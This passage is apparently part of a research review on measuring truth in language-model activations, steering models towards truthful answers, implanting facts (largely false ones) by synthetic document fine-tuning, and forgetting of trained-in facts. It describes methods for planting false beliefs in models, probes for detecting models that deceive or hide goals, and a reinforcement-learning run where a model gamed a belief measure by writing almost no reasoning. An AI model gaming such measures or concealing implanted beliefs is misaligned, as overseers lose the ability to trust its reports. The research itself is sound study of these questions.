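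Other changes also weakened the probes. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements that required counting over five cities, while a probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82. In some layers, putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. A probe trained on standalone sentences may therefore fail in a conversation.

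Marks and Tegmark found that probes carried over to new topics more reliably in larger models, but larger models may be more sensitive to changes in wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained new probes on the altered versions. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original statements. Negation did not reduce the score for the non-linear probe, but most other changes did, and the decline was steepest in the 70-billion-weight version. Because the team retrained the probes each time, the decline must come from the activations and not from probes fitted to different text. For a newly trained fact, a good probe result on one cleanly written sentence is weak evidence about the same fact in a misspelt or translated question.

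### True, treated as true, or merely familiar

A high probe score could mean that a statement is true, that the model treats it as true, or only that it resembles common text. For most of the statements used to train probes, all three go together. To find out which one a probe detects, researchers need cases where they differ:

| Statement | True | Model treats it as true | Resembles common text |
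|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| A popular error that the model has learned | No | Yes | Yes |
| An obscure fact that the model has not learned | Yes | No | No |

Negated sentences help to rule out the possibility that the truth direction reflects only familiarity. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on statements where the probable ending was the false one, so the truth direction must contain more than familiarity. However, adding the direction for likely text also changed many of the model's true-or-false judgements, with a score of 0.68 for making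 false statements seem true, and this result is still unexplained.

It is harder to separate what is true from what the model treats as true. Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements that their models had almost certainly learned, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. This is a serious limitation for verified facts that correct a popular error. A probe reads only activations, so it can't detect an error if nothing in the model reflects it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls knowledge about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

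A probe meant to detect truth can also end up detecting which answer the prompt asked for. If every training example comes from a prompt that asks for correct answers, the true answer and the requested answer are always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that ordinary validation cannot reveal which of the two the probe has learned, because they also match in the validation data. Adding examples in which they differ solved this for the main model tested, with an AUROC of 1.000 in its last layer. When Slocum and colleagues probed implanted false facts, they also implanted some true ones, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting traces of machine-written text.

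Another control is to keep the words the same and change the model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Cooney concluded that current detectors could not support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, later got much better results in the same setting. They trained classifiers on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. The best classifier, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, used activations from six layers across the final user and assistant turns. It distinguished a model that honestly denied having a hidden goal from one that gave the same denial falsely, with an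 AUROC of 0.995. The visible text was identical, so familiar wording cannot explain the result. Activations can therefore contain information about a model's own beliefs, though a simple probe trained on facts about cities may not find it.

### Hidden knowledge

Even if a probe detects truth, the model may not use that information in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models, which have only been pretrained, and their post-trained versions, which developers have fine-tuned to act as assistants. Probes identified the truth of negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Post-training corrected these answers. In the models that Laubrock traced, the change from the middle layers onwards was at the tokens after the statement, where post-training had mainly changed how the model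 used information it already had.

Gekhman and colleagues define this gap using a knowledge score, K. Each right answer is paired with each wrong one, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The ranking can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if K, averaged over many questions, is clearly higher with the probe than with any method based on outputs. The table shows how six possible answers to a real question, which company produces the Volvo B58, were scored for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

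| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

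The model would usually answer "BMW", although the probe ranks both correct answers first. Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, K was higher with the probe in all three models tested. The relative gap ranged from 14 per cent in Llama 3 to 57 per cent in Gemma 2. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

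The probe can't have learned these answers in training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on different questions. It also had to choose between answers to the same question, so a general measure of the model's uncertainty would not have been enough. But the study tested only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, and this knowledge can't be used if the model never generates the right answer. When the team used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among them.

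Work on newer models also suggests that recall is often the main obstacle. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a simpler test that gives the model only the first token of the right answer and checks whether it can finish it. Repeating the test with the first tokens of comparable wrong answers shows whether the model completes those just as readily. Anyone training verified facts into a model could use such tests to check whether a fact it gets wrong is missing or just hard to recall.

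### Shifting activations towards the truth

If a direction separates true from false answers, adding it to the activations might make answers more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this with attention heads. They trained a probe on each head of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model writes each token, the method replaces the output a of every selected head with

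a′ = a + α s θ

where θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, s is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. With α = 15, the shift is 15 standard deviations.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. A model can avoid false answers by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The method raised this score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent for LLaMA, while a prompt with example answers reached 49.5 per cent. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The shift also slightly improved results on three other sets of questions, including MMLU, where the score rose from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent.

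The method made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.16 to 2.48. Stronger shifts produced more "no comment" answers, and the combined score eventually fell.

Several newer methods do better. *IDEEA* (2026) replaces the single fixed direction with one that depends on the input. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares a number of methods on TruthfulQA, including A-LQR, which uses a technique from control engineering to calculate the shifts. These are some of its results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, in per cent:

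| Method | Combined score | Truthful | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 50.6 | 96.1 | 51.9 |
| Inference-time intervention | 47.5 | 50.2 | 94.7 | 54.0 |
| ActAdd | 59.0 | 67.9 | 86.8 | 35.3 |
| ODESteer | 63.5 | 66.2 | 95.9 | 52.9 |
| A-LQR | 67.8 | 73.2 | 92.7 | 48.8 |

The original method had no benefit in this model, and ActAdd made it more truthful but greatly reduced its general knowledge. This can happen in large models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one honesty method lowered a 70-billion-weight Llama model's MMLU score by 16 points, because it also shifted activations that needed no correction. Side effects are hard to predict from the steering directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three models, the similarity between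 two directions explained at most 23 per cent of how much steering one behaviour changed another.

### Why steering cannot supply a missing fact

Inference-time intervention adds the same vector to an attention head's output for every question. Facts specific to a question, such as the maker of a bus or the capital of a country, must therefore come from what the model has already stored. The intervention can help the model give a correct answer that it ranks slightly too low, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

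Ying and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They steered an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering with directions found from single domains raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average. The effect was largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering with the direction shared by all domains lowered the ratio by about 7 per cent, so the best direction for detecting falsehood may be a poor one for correcting it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in seven models steered with probe directions.

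*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) explains that steering changes a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. The model therefore answers as it did before once the steering stops.

Li and colleagues note that an operator can make the shift permanent because it is constant and can be added to the model's bias terms, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds to its result. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering direction into edits of individual components. On TruthfulQA, this made two models favour truthful answers more often than rival methods did, with a similar loss of other abilities. Such edits make a general tendency towards truthful answers last, but they rely on facts the model already has, so an operator would have to train in any that are missing.

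## Whether a model believes an implanted fact

After training, a model may give a new answer because it treats the fact as true, or only because it has learned to give that answer to that kind of question. Slocum and colleagues designed their tests of belief depth to separate these possibilities. They compare an implanted fact with what the model learned in pretraining, in three respects:

- whether the model uses the fact in related tasks without a reminder
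- whether it holds to the fact when asked to scrutinise it, or when someone argues against it
- whether its activations for the fact resemble those for ordinary knowledge.

### Twenty-four false facts, three methods

The team wrote 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility. Nine are egregious, such as honeybees flying at over 80 miles an hour to defend their colony. Five are subtle, such as young children dreaming only in black and white. Another five concern events from before the model's training data ended. In one of these, Kansas voters approve a constitutional amendment on abortion that they actually rejected in 2022. The last five concern later events, such as President Trump abandoning the April 2025 tariffs within days.

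Each implanted fact is a story several paragraphs long. In the cake story, professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter and add olive oil and vinegar to the batter. The detail makes the central claim more believable and specifies some of its consequences. For example, a story about a different law of gravity has to specify whether the year would still be the same length.

Slocum and colleagues implanted one story at a time into a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained it on 40,000 machine-written documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per story, or $16 with a cheaper model. For comparison, they had a language model write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective. They also split each story into single-sentence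 claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.

Another language model compared each answer with descriptions of the true and false versions and marked which one the answer fitted better. The belief rate is the share of answers that fit the false version, leaving out ambiguous ones. If 60 of 100 answers fit the false 450°F, 20 fit the true 350°F and 20 are ambiguous, the rate is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

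### From a direct question to a maintenance budget

The cake story shows how the tests differ in difficulty. A model could answer a direct question about how hot the oven should be by repeating a phrase from its training documents. In a downstream task, it has to write the control program for a smart oven, or a web page with a sample recipe. It must then choose a temperature as one detail of a larger job, in a format very unlike the training documents.

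A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. Here the model estimates a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so a model that believes the false temperature should assume more wear. A fourth kind of question is about a direct consequence, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens.

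After SDF, the model usually used the implanted fact in all of these, though less often in downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. The false law of gravity also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The best prompt did about as well. AlphaEdit failed, often implanting one consequence of a story without the rest. Each edit links one subject to one object, and a claim about the margin of a vote makes little sense without its context. Making more edits per claim did not help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for short associations, but many verified facts also need more context than one subject and one object can hold.

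The table shows how the results for SDF varied with plausibility.

| Class of false fact | Used in related tasks | Held under challenge | Detected by the strictest probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Usually, but less in downstream tasks | Often not | Yes |
| Subtle | Usually | Mostly | Yes |
| Events within the training period | Usually | Mostly | Two of five |
| Later events | Usually | Mostly | None |

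The figures for later events are the hardest to interpret. The model already tended to favour many of these stories before training. It also refused to answer half of the direct questions about them before training and 20 per cent afterwards, and the scores exclude these refusals.

### Debate, self-critique and longer reasoning

Facts implanted by SDF withstood challenges much better than facts implanted by prompting. In one test, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Its belief in the implanted fact fell only slightly after SDF, but substantially when the fact had come from a prompt.

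In another test, the model had to identify what was wrong with an answer based on the false story. After SDF it usually missed the falsehood, except in the least plausible stories. The model trained on the Kansas story objected to a detail about the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The original model, given the same story in a prompt, replied that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment. Models found more errors when told that a different model had written the text.

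In the debates, a second language model argued against the implanted fact for four turns. SDF models mostly kept to their position and often argued back with supporting details from the training story, while prompted models often gave way. Not every debate was a hard test. In one about Kansas, the opponent mainly argued that a 52 to 48 result was too narrow to change the law so quickly, which is a weak argument against a story that is false.

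In a harder test, the model read complete accounts of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. Egregious facts did poorly on this test after SDF too.

The team also tested whether more reasoning would expose the falsehoods. They implanted six facts, none about later events, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked it to reason in more steps, more rigorously or for longer, or set the length of its reasoning directly. None of these changes consistently reduced its belief in the implanted facts. In one answer the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. It switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true answer on egregious facts, but to the false one on more plausible facts.

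This is good evidence that a little extra reasoning does not undo SDF. But the reasoning never exceeded about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues also point out that developers may not have trained such models to question their own factual beliefs. A model trained to do so could behave differently.

### Why one probe reads a falsehood as true and another detects it

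The researchers first trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about how to classify real companies, artists, plants and so on, then applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Both SDF and prompting usually passed, except on the most egregious facts. But the prompted model often abandoned the implanted facts in a debate, so passing a standard probe is not enough to establish belief.

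Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They reason that if such a probe can identify an implanted falsehood, the activations may still reflect that it is false, even when the model's answers do not.

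A simplified example shows how the two probes can disagree. Suppose activations have two entries, one for apparent truth and one for how surprising a statement is. Ordinary true statements are at (1, 0), ordinary false ones at (−1, 0), implanted falsehoods at (1, 1) and implanted truths at (1, 0.2). A standard probe trained only on ordinary statements might learn w = (1, 0), which gives both kinds of implanted fact a score of 1, the same as ordinary truths. An adversarial probe, whose training includes implanted facts, could learn w = (1, −1.5), which gives implanted falsehoods −0.5, implanted truths 0.7 and ordinary truths 1. The standard probe could not learn to use the surprise entry because it is 0 for every ordinary statement.

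In the experiment, the adversarial probes identified most implanted falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events within the training period and all of those about later events. The team found no single direction that separated the missed falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

A probe may detect an implanted fact for reasons unrelated to disbelief. To see what the adversarial probe relied on, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. Some components responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected how the documents presented the fact. Implanting true facts as a control only partly rules this out, because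 writing about something false may call for more expressions of surprise than writing about something true. Even so, a capable model could in principle use such traces to identify which of its beliefs came from synthetic documents.

### Plausibility, variety and model size

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts a model would come to believe. Before training, they measured the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in two-choice questions, which is roughly its prior belief in the fact. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts on most tests. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

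The team also varied how many different prompts were used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. Using more prompts made little difference to belief on direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using a larger set for the same amount of training. For one egregious fact, training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief on direct questions from 80 to 50 per cent.

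Models were more likely to believe an implanted fact when the documents stated it clearly and never contradicted it. The documents' realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one. Citing a reputable source for a verified fact may therefore not make a model give it more weight.

In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. The team also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations, and the largest believed the implanted facts especially strongly. These models are now well behind the best, so the trend is weak evidence about current systems.

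### Documents that warn of their own falsity

In another experiment, every synthetic document began with a notice that it was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even when it listed which parts of the story were false. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but the training evidently did not make use of that ability.

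A later study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, used six outrageous claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The researchers generated thousands of plausible documents about each claim, and models came to believe the claims despite warnings that they were false. The effect was stronger than Slocum and colleagues found for egregious facts. An invented sporting result may conflict with less of what a model has learned than a new law of gravity does.

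A warning did work when Slocum and colleagues put it in the prompt of training conversations, where it called the story false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. The team thinks the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was much less effective at the top of a document.

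In an online discussion of *Negation neglect*, the study that used the Sheeran claim, one commenter argues that SDF seems to work for somewhat surprising reasons and may therefore be less reliable in future models. A more immediate problem for verified facts is that a document repeating a popular error many times to refute it might strengthen the error. It is safer to state the correct fact directly and write documents that rely on it.

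### Believing whatever stands in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any fact that an operator places inside a particular tag in the prompt. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, each training document follows a tag containing the fact that the document assumes. The model learns to predict the document but not the tag. If this works, the model learns to treat whatever is in the tag as true, instead of learning one particular fact.

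They used about 10,000 false facts from 31 subject areas, and tested the model on others it had not seen in training. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. For simple questions, the belief rate in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 with 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1 on average.

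The same language model wrote both the training and test facts, which may have made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. This larger model was mostly following the tag openly, so the smaller model's result may not carry over to more capable models.

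The model's belief was also weaker when challenged. In one test, a user questioned the model's answer and then claimed that authoritative references contradicted it. Across four conversations on each of 80 facts, the trained model kept to the fact 47 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Models that had received ordinary SDF on a single fact kept to it more often. A tag is therefore a poor substitute for changing the weights if the model has to keep to the fact when a user disputes it.

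### Reading the activations with a Jacobian lens

Since the model might only have learned to go along with the tag, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words towards which an intermediate activation pushes the model's output. For the residual stream hₗ after layer l, it fits a matrix

Jₗ ≈ ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

which describes how small changes at layer l change the final vector. Multiplying hₗ by Jₗ converts it into the form of a final vector, and the model's usual last step then turns this into a score for every token.

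The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model reads a fact in the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
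| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, the model trained with tags responded to false and true facts almost identically. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so using a lens made for the original model does not by itself explain the low count.

Other results make this less convincing. When the researchers put simple false statements in the prompt without a tag, the falsity count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. Training had weakened this response to falsehoods in general, not only inside the tag. Across facts, the count also had practically no correlation (0.03) with how often the model held to a fact when challenged. The lens gives useful evidence about the average difference between models, but it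 did not measure how firmly this model believed any particular fact.

### When the measure becomes the target

The trained model still sometimes mentioned that a fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage this, rewarding an answer only if it acted on the fact without naming its source. This raised the share of conversations in which the model held to the fact from 47 to 55 per cent, and raised the model's performance to that of ordinary SDF on some other tests.

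The higher belief rate is harder to interpret because the reward was nearly the same as the rate. Before this training, if a model never mentions the tag, that is some evidence that it treats the fact as its own knowledge. Afterwards, it may only have learned not to mention the tag. In one failed run, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to cite the prompt. In another, with a more lenient reward, the rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78 to 93 per cent of the answers that followed the fact still cited the prompt.

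Sutradhar and Roger used different kinds of question for their main tests and left the lens out of the reward. After reinforcement learning, the correlation between the falsity count and holding to a fact was −0.37, in the expected direction. These checks help, but the researchers accept that the higher rates may overstate belief. Anyone who trained verified facts into a model and repeatedly adjusted the method to improve one test of belief would face the same problem, so some tests have to be kept out of both training and the choice of method.

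### Is there one belief to measure?

Some researchers object that there may be no single belief for these tests to find. On this view, a model has many belief-like tendencies, such as answering a direct question in one way and criticising a text in another. For example, the same model both used the false law of gravity and rejected it. If these tendencies can vary independently, a developer could improve the one that a test measures without changing the others.

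High scores on direct and multiple-choice questions do not show that a model believes a fact, because it may be pretending. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a false story and told it to pretend that the story was true, and it scored well on both kinds of question. Its score fell sharply when the prompt also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the same instruction had little effect on models trained with SDF.

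In a further test, giving the false answer would have harmed someone. For subtle facts and events within the training period, the pretending model dropped the false claim much more often than the SDF model. This suggests that SDF does more than make a model role-play. However, the test assumes that a model stops pretending when harm is at stake. That depends on the model's safety training and may not be true of every model.

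One reply to the objection is that belief depth doesn't require a single belief. Slocum and colleagues compare an implanted fact with ordinary knowledge, which is also uneven. Haller and colleagues found that typos and translation could disrupt how models represent facts learned in pretraining. If an implanted fact varies no more than an ordinary one, it is reasonable to call it a belief. This seems right for practical purposes, as long as researchers report the results separately instead of combining them into one score. For example, someone who wants correct oven programs needs to know how often the programs are correct, regardless of what the model says in a debate.

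Critics also doubt that behavioural tests will remain useful once models can recognise that someone has altered their beliefs. Slocum and colleagues ran a simple test of this concern by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a public article about SDF before implanting the facts. This did not reduce the model's belief in them, but training on a description of a technique does not necessarily enable a model to recognise the technique's effects.

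A stricter test would train the model itself to tell implanted falsehoods from true facts on half of the examples, then test whether it could classify the other half. If it could not, that would be much stronger evidence that it had no usable information about which facts were false. The adversarial probes are a limited version of this test because they can find only a single direction, yet they already detected most of the falsehoods.

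### What carries over to true facts

All 24 facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted for their main tests were false. They also implanted 20 true facts, but only as controls for the probes, so there is no comparable evidence on how well true facts hold up in debates or Fermi estimates.

If a true fact agrees with the model's other knowledge, asking the model to reason from first principles or pointing to related facts should support that fact rather than expose a contradiction. Obscure truths are most similar to the invented later events, and the adversarial probes detected none of those events.

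Implanting a truth that contradicts a popular error is less certain to work. The model's prior probability for a statement predicted success better than its stated opinion did, so a true statement with a low prior may need as many varied documents as a subtle falsehood. Longer reasoning may not help, because on plausible topics the Qwen model's answers more often changed from true to false. Related knowledge could still favour the truth, but only if the model has learned it and uses it.

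A deeply implanted mistake would also be hard to correct in conversation. The SDF models often defended false stories with invented details. Some errors survive even careful checking, and nothing in the method would prevent a model trained on them from defending them in the same way against users who know better.

The most informative tests would involve training a model on verified facts it initially gets wrong, and using the same practical tasks, estimates and debates before and after training.

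## Whether trained-in facts survive later training

Developers usually keep training a model after they have trained facts into it. They may add more facts, train it on another subject or turn it into an assistant, and each step changes weights that the earlier facts depend on. Wrong answers are the usual sign of catastrophic forgetting, but they can have other causes.

Suppose a model learned that the invented metal Zorvathine melts when cooled, but after further training it answers that Zorvathine melts when heated. The later training may have erased the fact, or the weights may still favour it but the model no longer gives it in answer to ordinary questions, which is a loss of access. The model may also answer with something it learned more recently, whether or not the older fact is still stored. Developers have to train an erased fact in again, while restoring access to a stored one may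 take much less work.

### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained 20 invented facts into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, merging each fact's own rank-16 LoRA correction into the weights before training the next. In one version, the training data repeated a single sentence in two fixed formats. In another, it was 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule it contradicts.

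They tested each fact with five types of question that the model had not seen in training:

| Type | What the question asks about Zorvathine | Answer required by strict grading |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How it changes between solid and liquid | It melts below −10°C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10°C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn the solid metal into a liquid | Cool it below −10°C |
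| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it can hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it responds to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal | It would melt |

A model passes lenient grading but fails strict grading if it correctly states that Zorvathine melts when cooled, yet recommends a furnace to liquefy it. Training on repeated statements of one fact left a wide gap between the two grades, which varied examples narrowed to 3 or 4 percentage points. Repeating the sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

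After training the model on the twentieth fact, the researchers retested it on the first 19. The table gives strict accuracy on all question types except the counterfactual ones.

| Training used for every fact | Accuracy on earlier facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1 |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13 |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward KL | 27 |
| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse KL | 31 |
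| Varied examples | 46 |

Forward KL weights differences between teacher and student by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. All three kinds of distillation used the same varied prompts as the fine-tuning in the last row, so the prompts alone do not explain why that fine-tuning did better. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 per cent for repeated statements and 36.8 per cent for varied examples. So even with the better method, the model could not answer most questions about earlier facts after only 20 facts.

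The team also tried to stop successive LoRA corrections from interfering with each other by penalising each new one for using the same input directions as earlier ones. The penalty cut the average overlap, which was already tiny, by more than half. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it, too small a difference to show a benefit.

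### How the next facts are trained

Every fact in these sequences had the same kind of training data, so the results cannot show whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make later training less destructive. To separate these effects, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one original fact and then on ten later ones, choosing the kind of data for the original fact independently of the kind for the later ones. They tested 24 original facts, with three runs each. The figures are strict accuracy on the original fact after the later training.

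| Data for the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements (%) | Later facts from varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the original fact itself lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Surprisingly, the model did well on an original fact learned from one repeated sentence when varied examples followed. The later examples may have taught the model how to answer questions from facts it could previously only recite.

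Good documents about a set of verified facts are therefore not enough to make the facts last in a model. Whoever trains the model next has at least as much influence on whether they last, and may be working on something quite different. Varied documents are still necessary for the model to be able to use the facts.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

To look for traces of facts that the model no longer gave, the researchers tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence per fact. They scaled it so that 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after training on the fact. For example, if training raised a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10 and training on later facts lowered it to −19, the sentence would score 0.7, because it kept 21 of the 30 points it had gained.

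With repeated statements, the model failed every strict question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. The older fact had still left a clear trace in the weights in these cases, since the sentence stating it had kept a median of 69 per cent of its gain. Replacement accounts for most of the 327 wrong answers, as 68.8 per cent of them contained material from a fact that the model had learned later.

This suggests that the facts were not completely erased. But the researchers did not recover any of the forgotten facts, and a higher probability for one sentence does not guarantee that the model can still produce the right answer. Training on 20 short, surprising statements might also make all such statements more probable, which would inflate the 69 per cent.

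Some of the forgetting could also reflect general damage. After the model learned 20 facts from varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. But with the trained facts in the prompt, it answered 77.4 per cent of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with about 46 per cent without them. Most of the loss on those questions must therefore be in recalling the facts rather than reasoning with them.

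O'Neill and colleagues did not control how far each method moved the weights. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and forgetting tends to increase with the size of the change. The advantage of varied examples may come partly from smaller weight changes, which a developer could also get in other ways. The researchers also chose facts that contradicted what the model had learned. They did not test true facts that fit its existing knowledge, which should need smaller changes.

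### Why new facts disturb old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a small transformer with about 44 million weights learned invented biographies, testing it on wordings it had not seen. The model first learned how common each answer was, for example how many people came from Shanghai. Its accuracy then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people, while its attention learned to connect names to answers. The model learned facts about individuals only after this period.

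As soon as a model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered. Fine-tuning on new people has to undo those answers before it can teach the right ones. Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, performance on the original people collapsed, although the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where new key-value pairs interfered with old ones. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this collapse. This is one of the few results about true facts a model has already learned, and it suggests that training on some of them again carries little risk for the rest.

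A collapse in accuracy can also partly reverse without retraining on the lost facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers overlapped with those in B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

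Their explanation uses a two-layer network. The key for each fact consists of a part μ that all keys share and a part eᵢ of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

In high dimensions the individual parts are almost at right angles, so the dot product of any two different keys is about α. When training corrects the error δ on a new fact with key k_new, it changes the first weight matrix in proportion to −δk_newᵀ. The vector that this matrix produces for an old fact with key k_old therefore moves by

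−δ(k_new · k_old) ≈ −αδ

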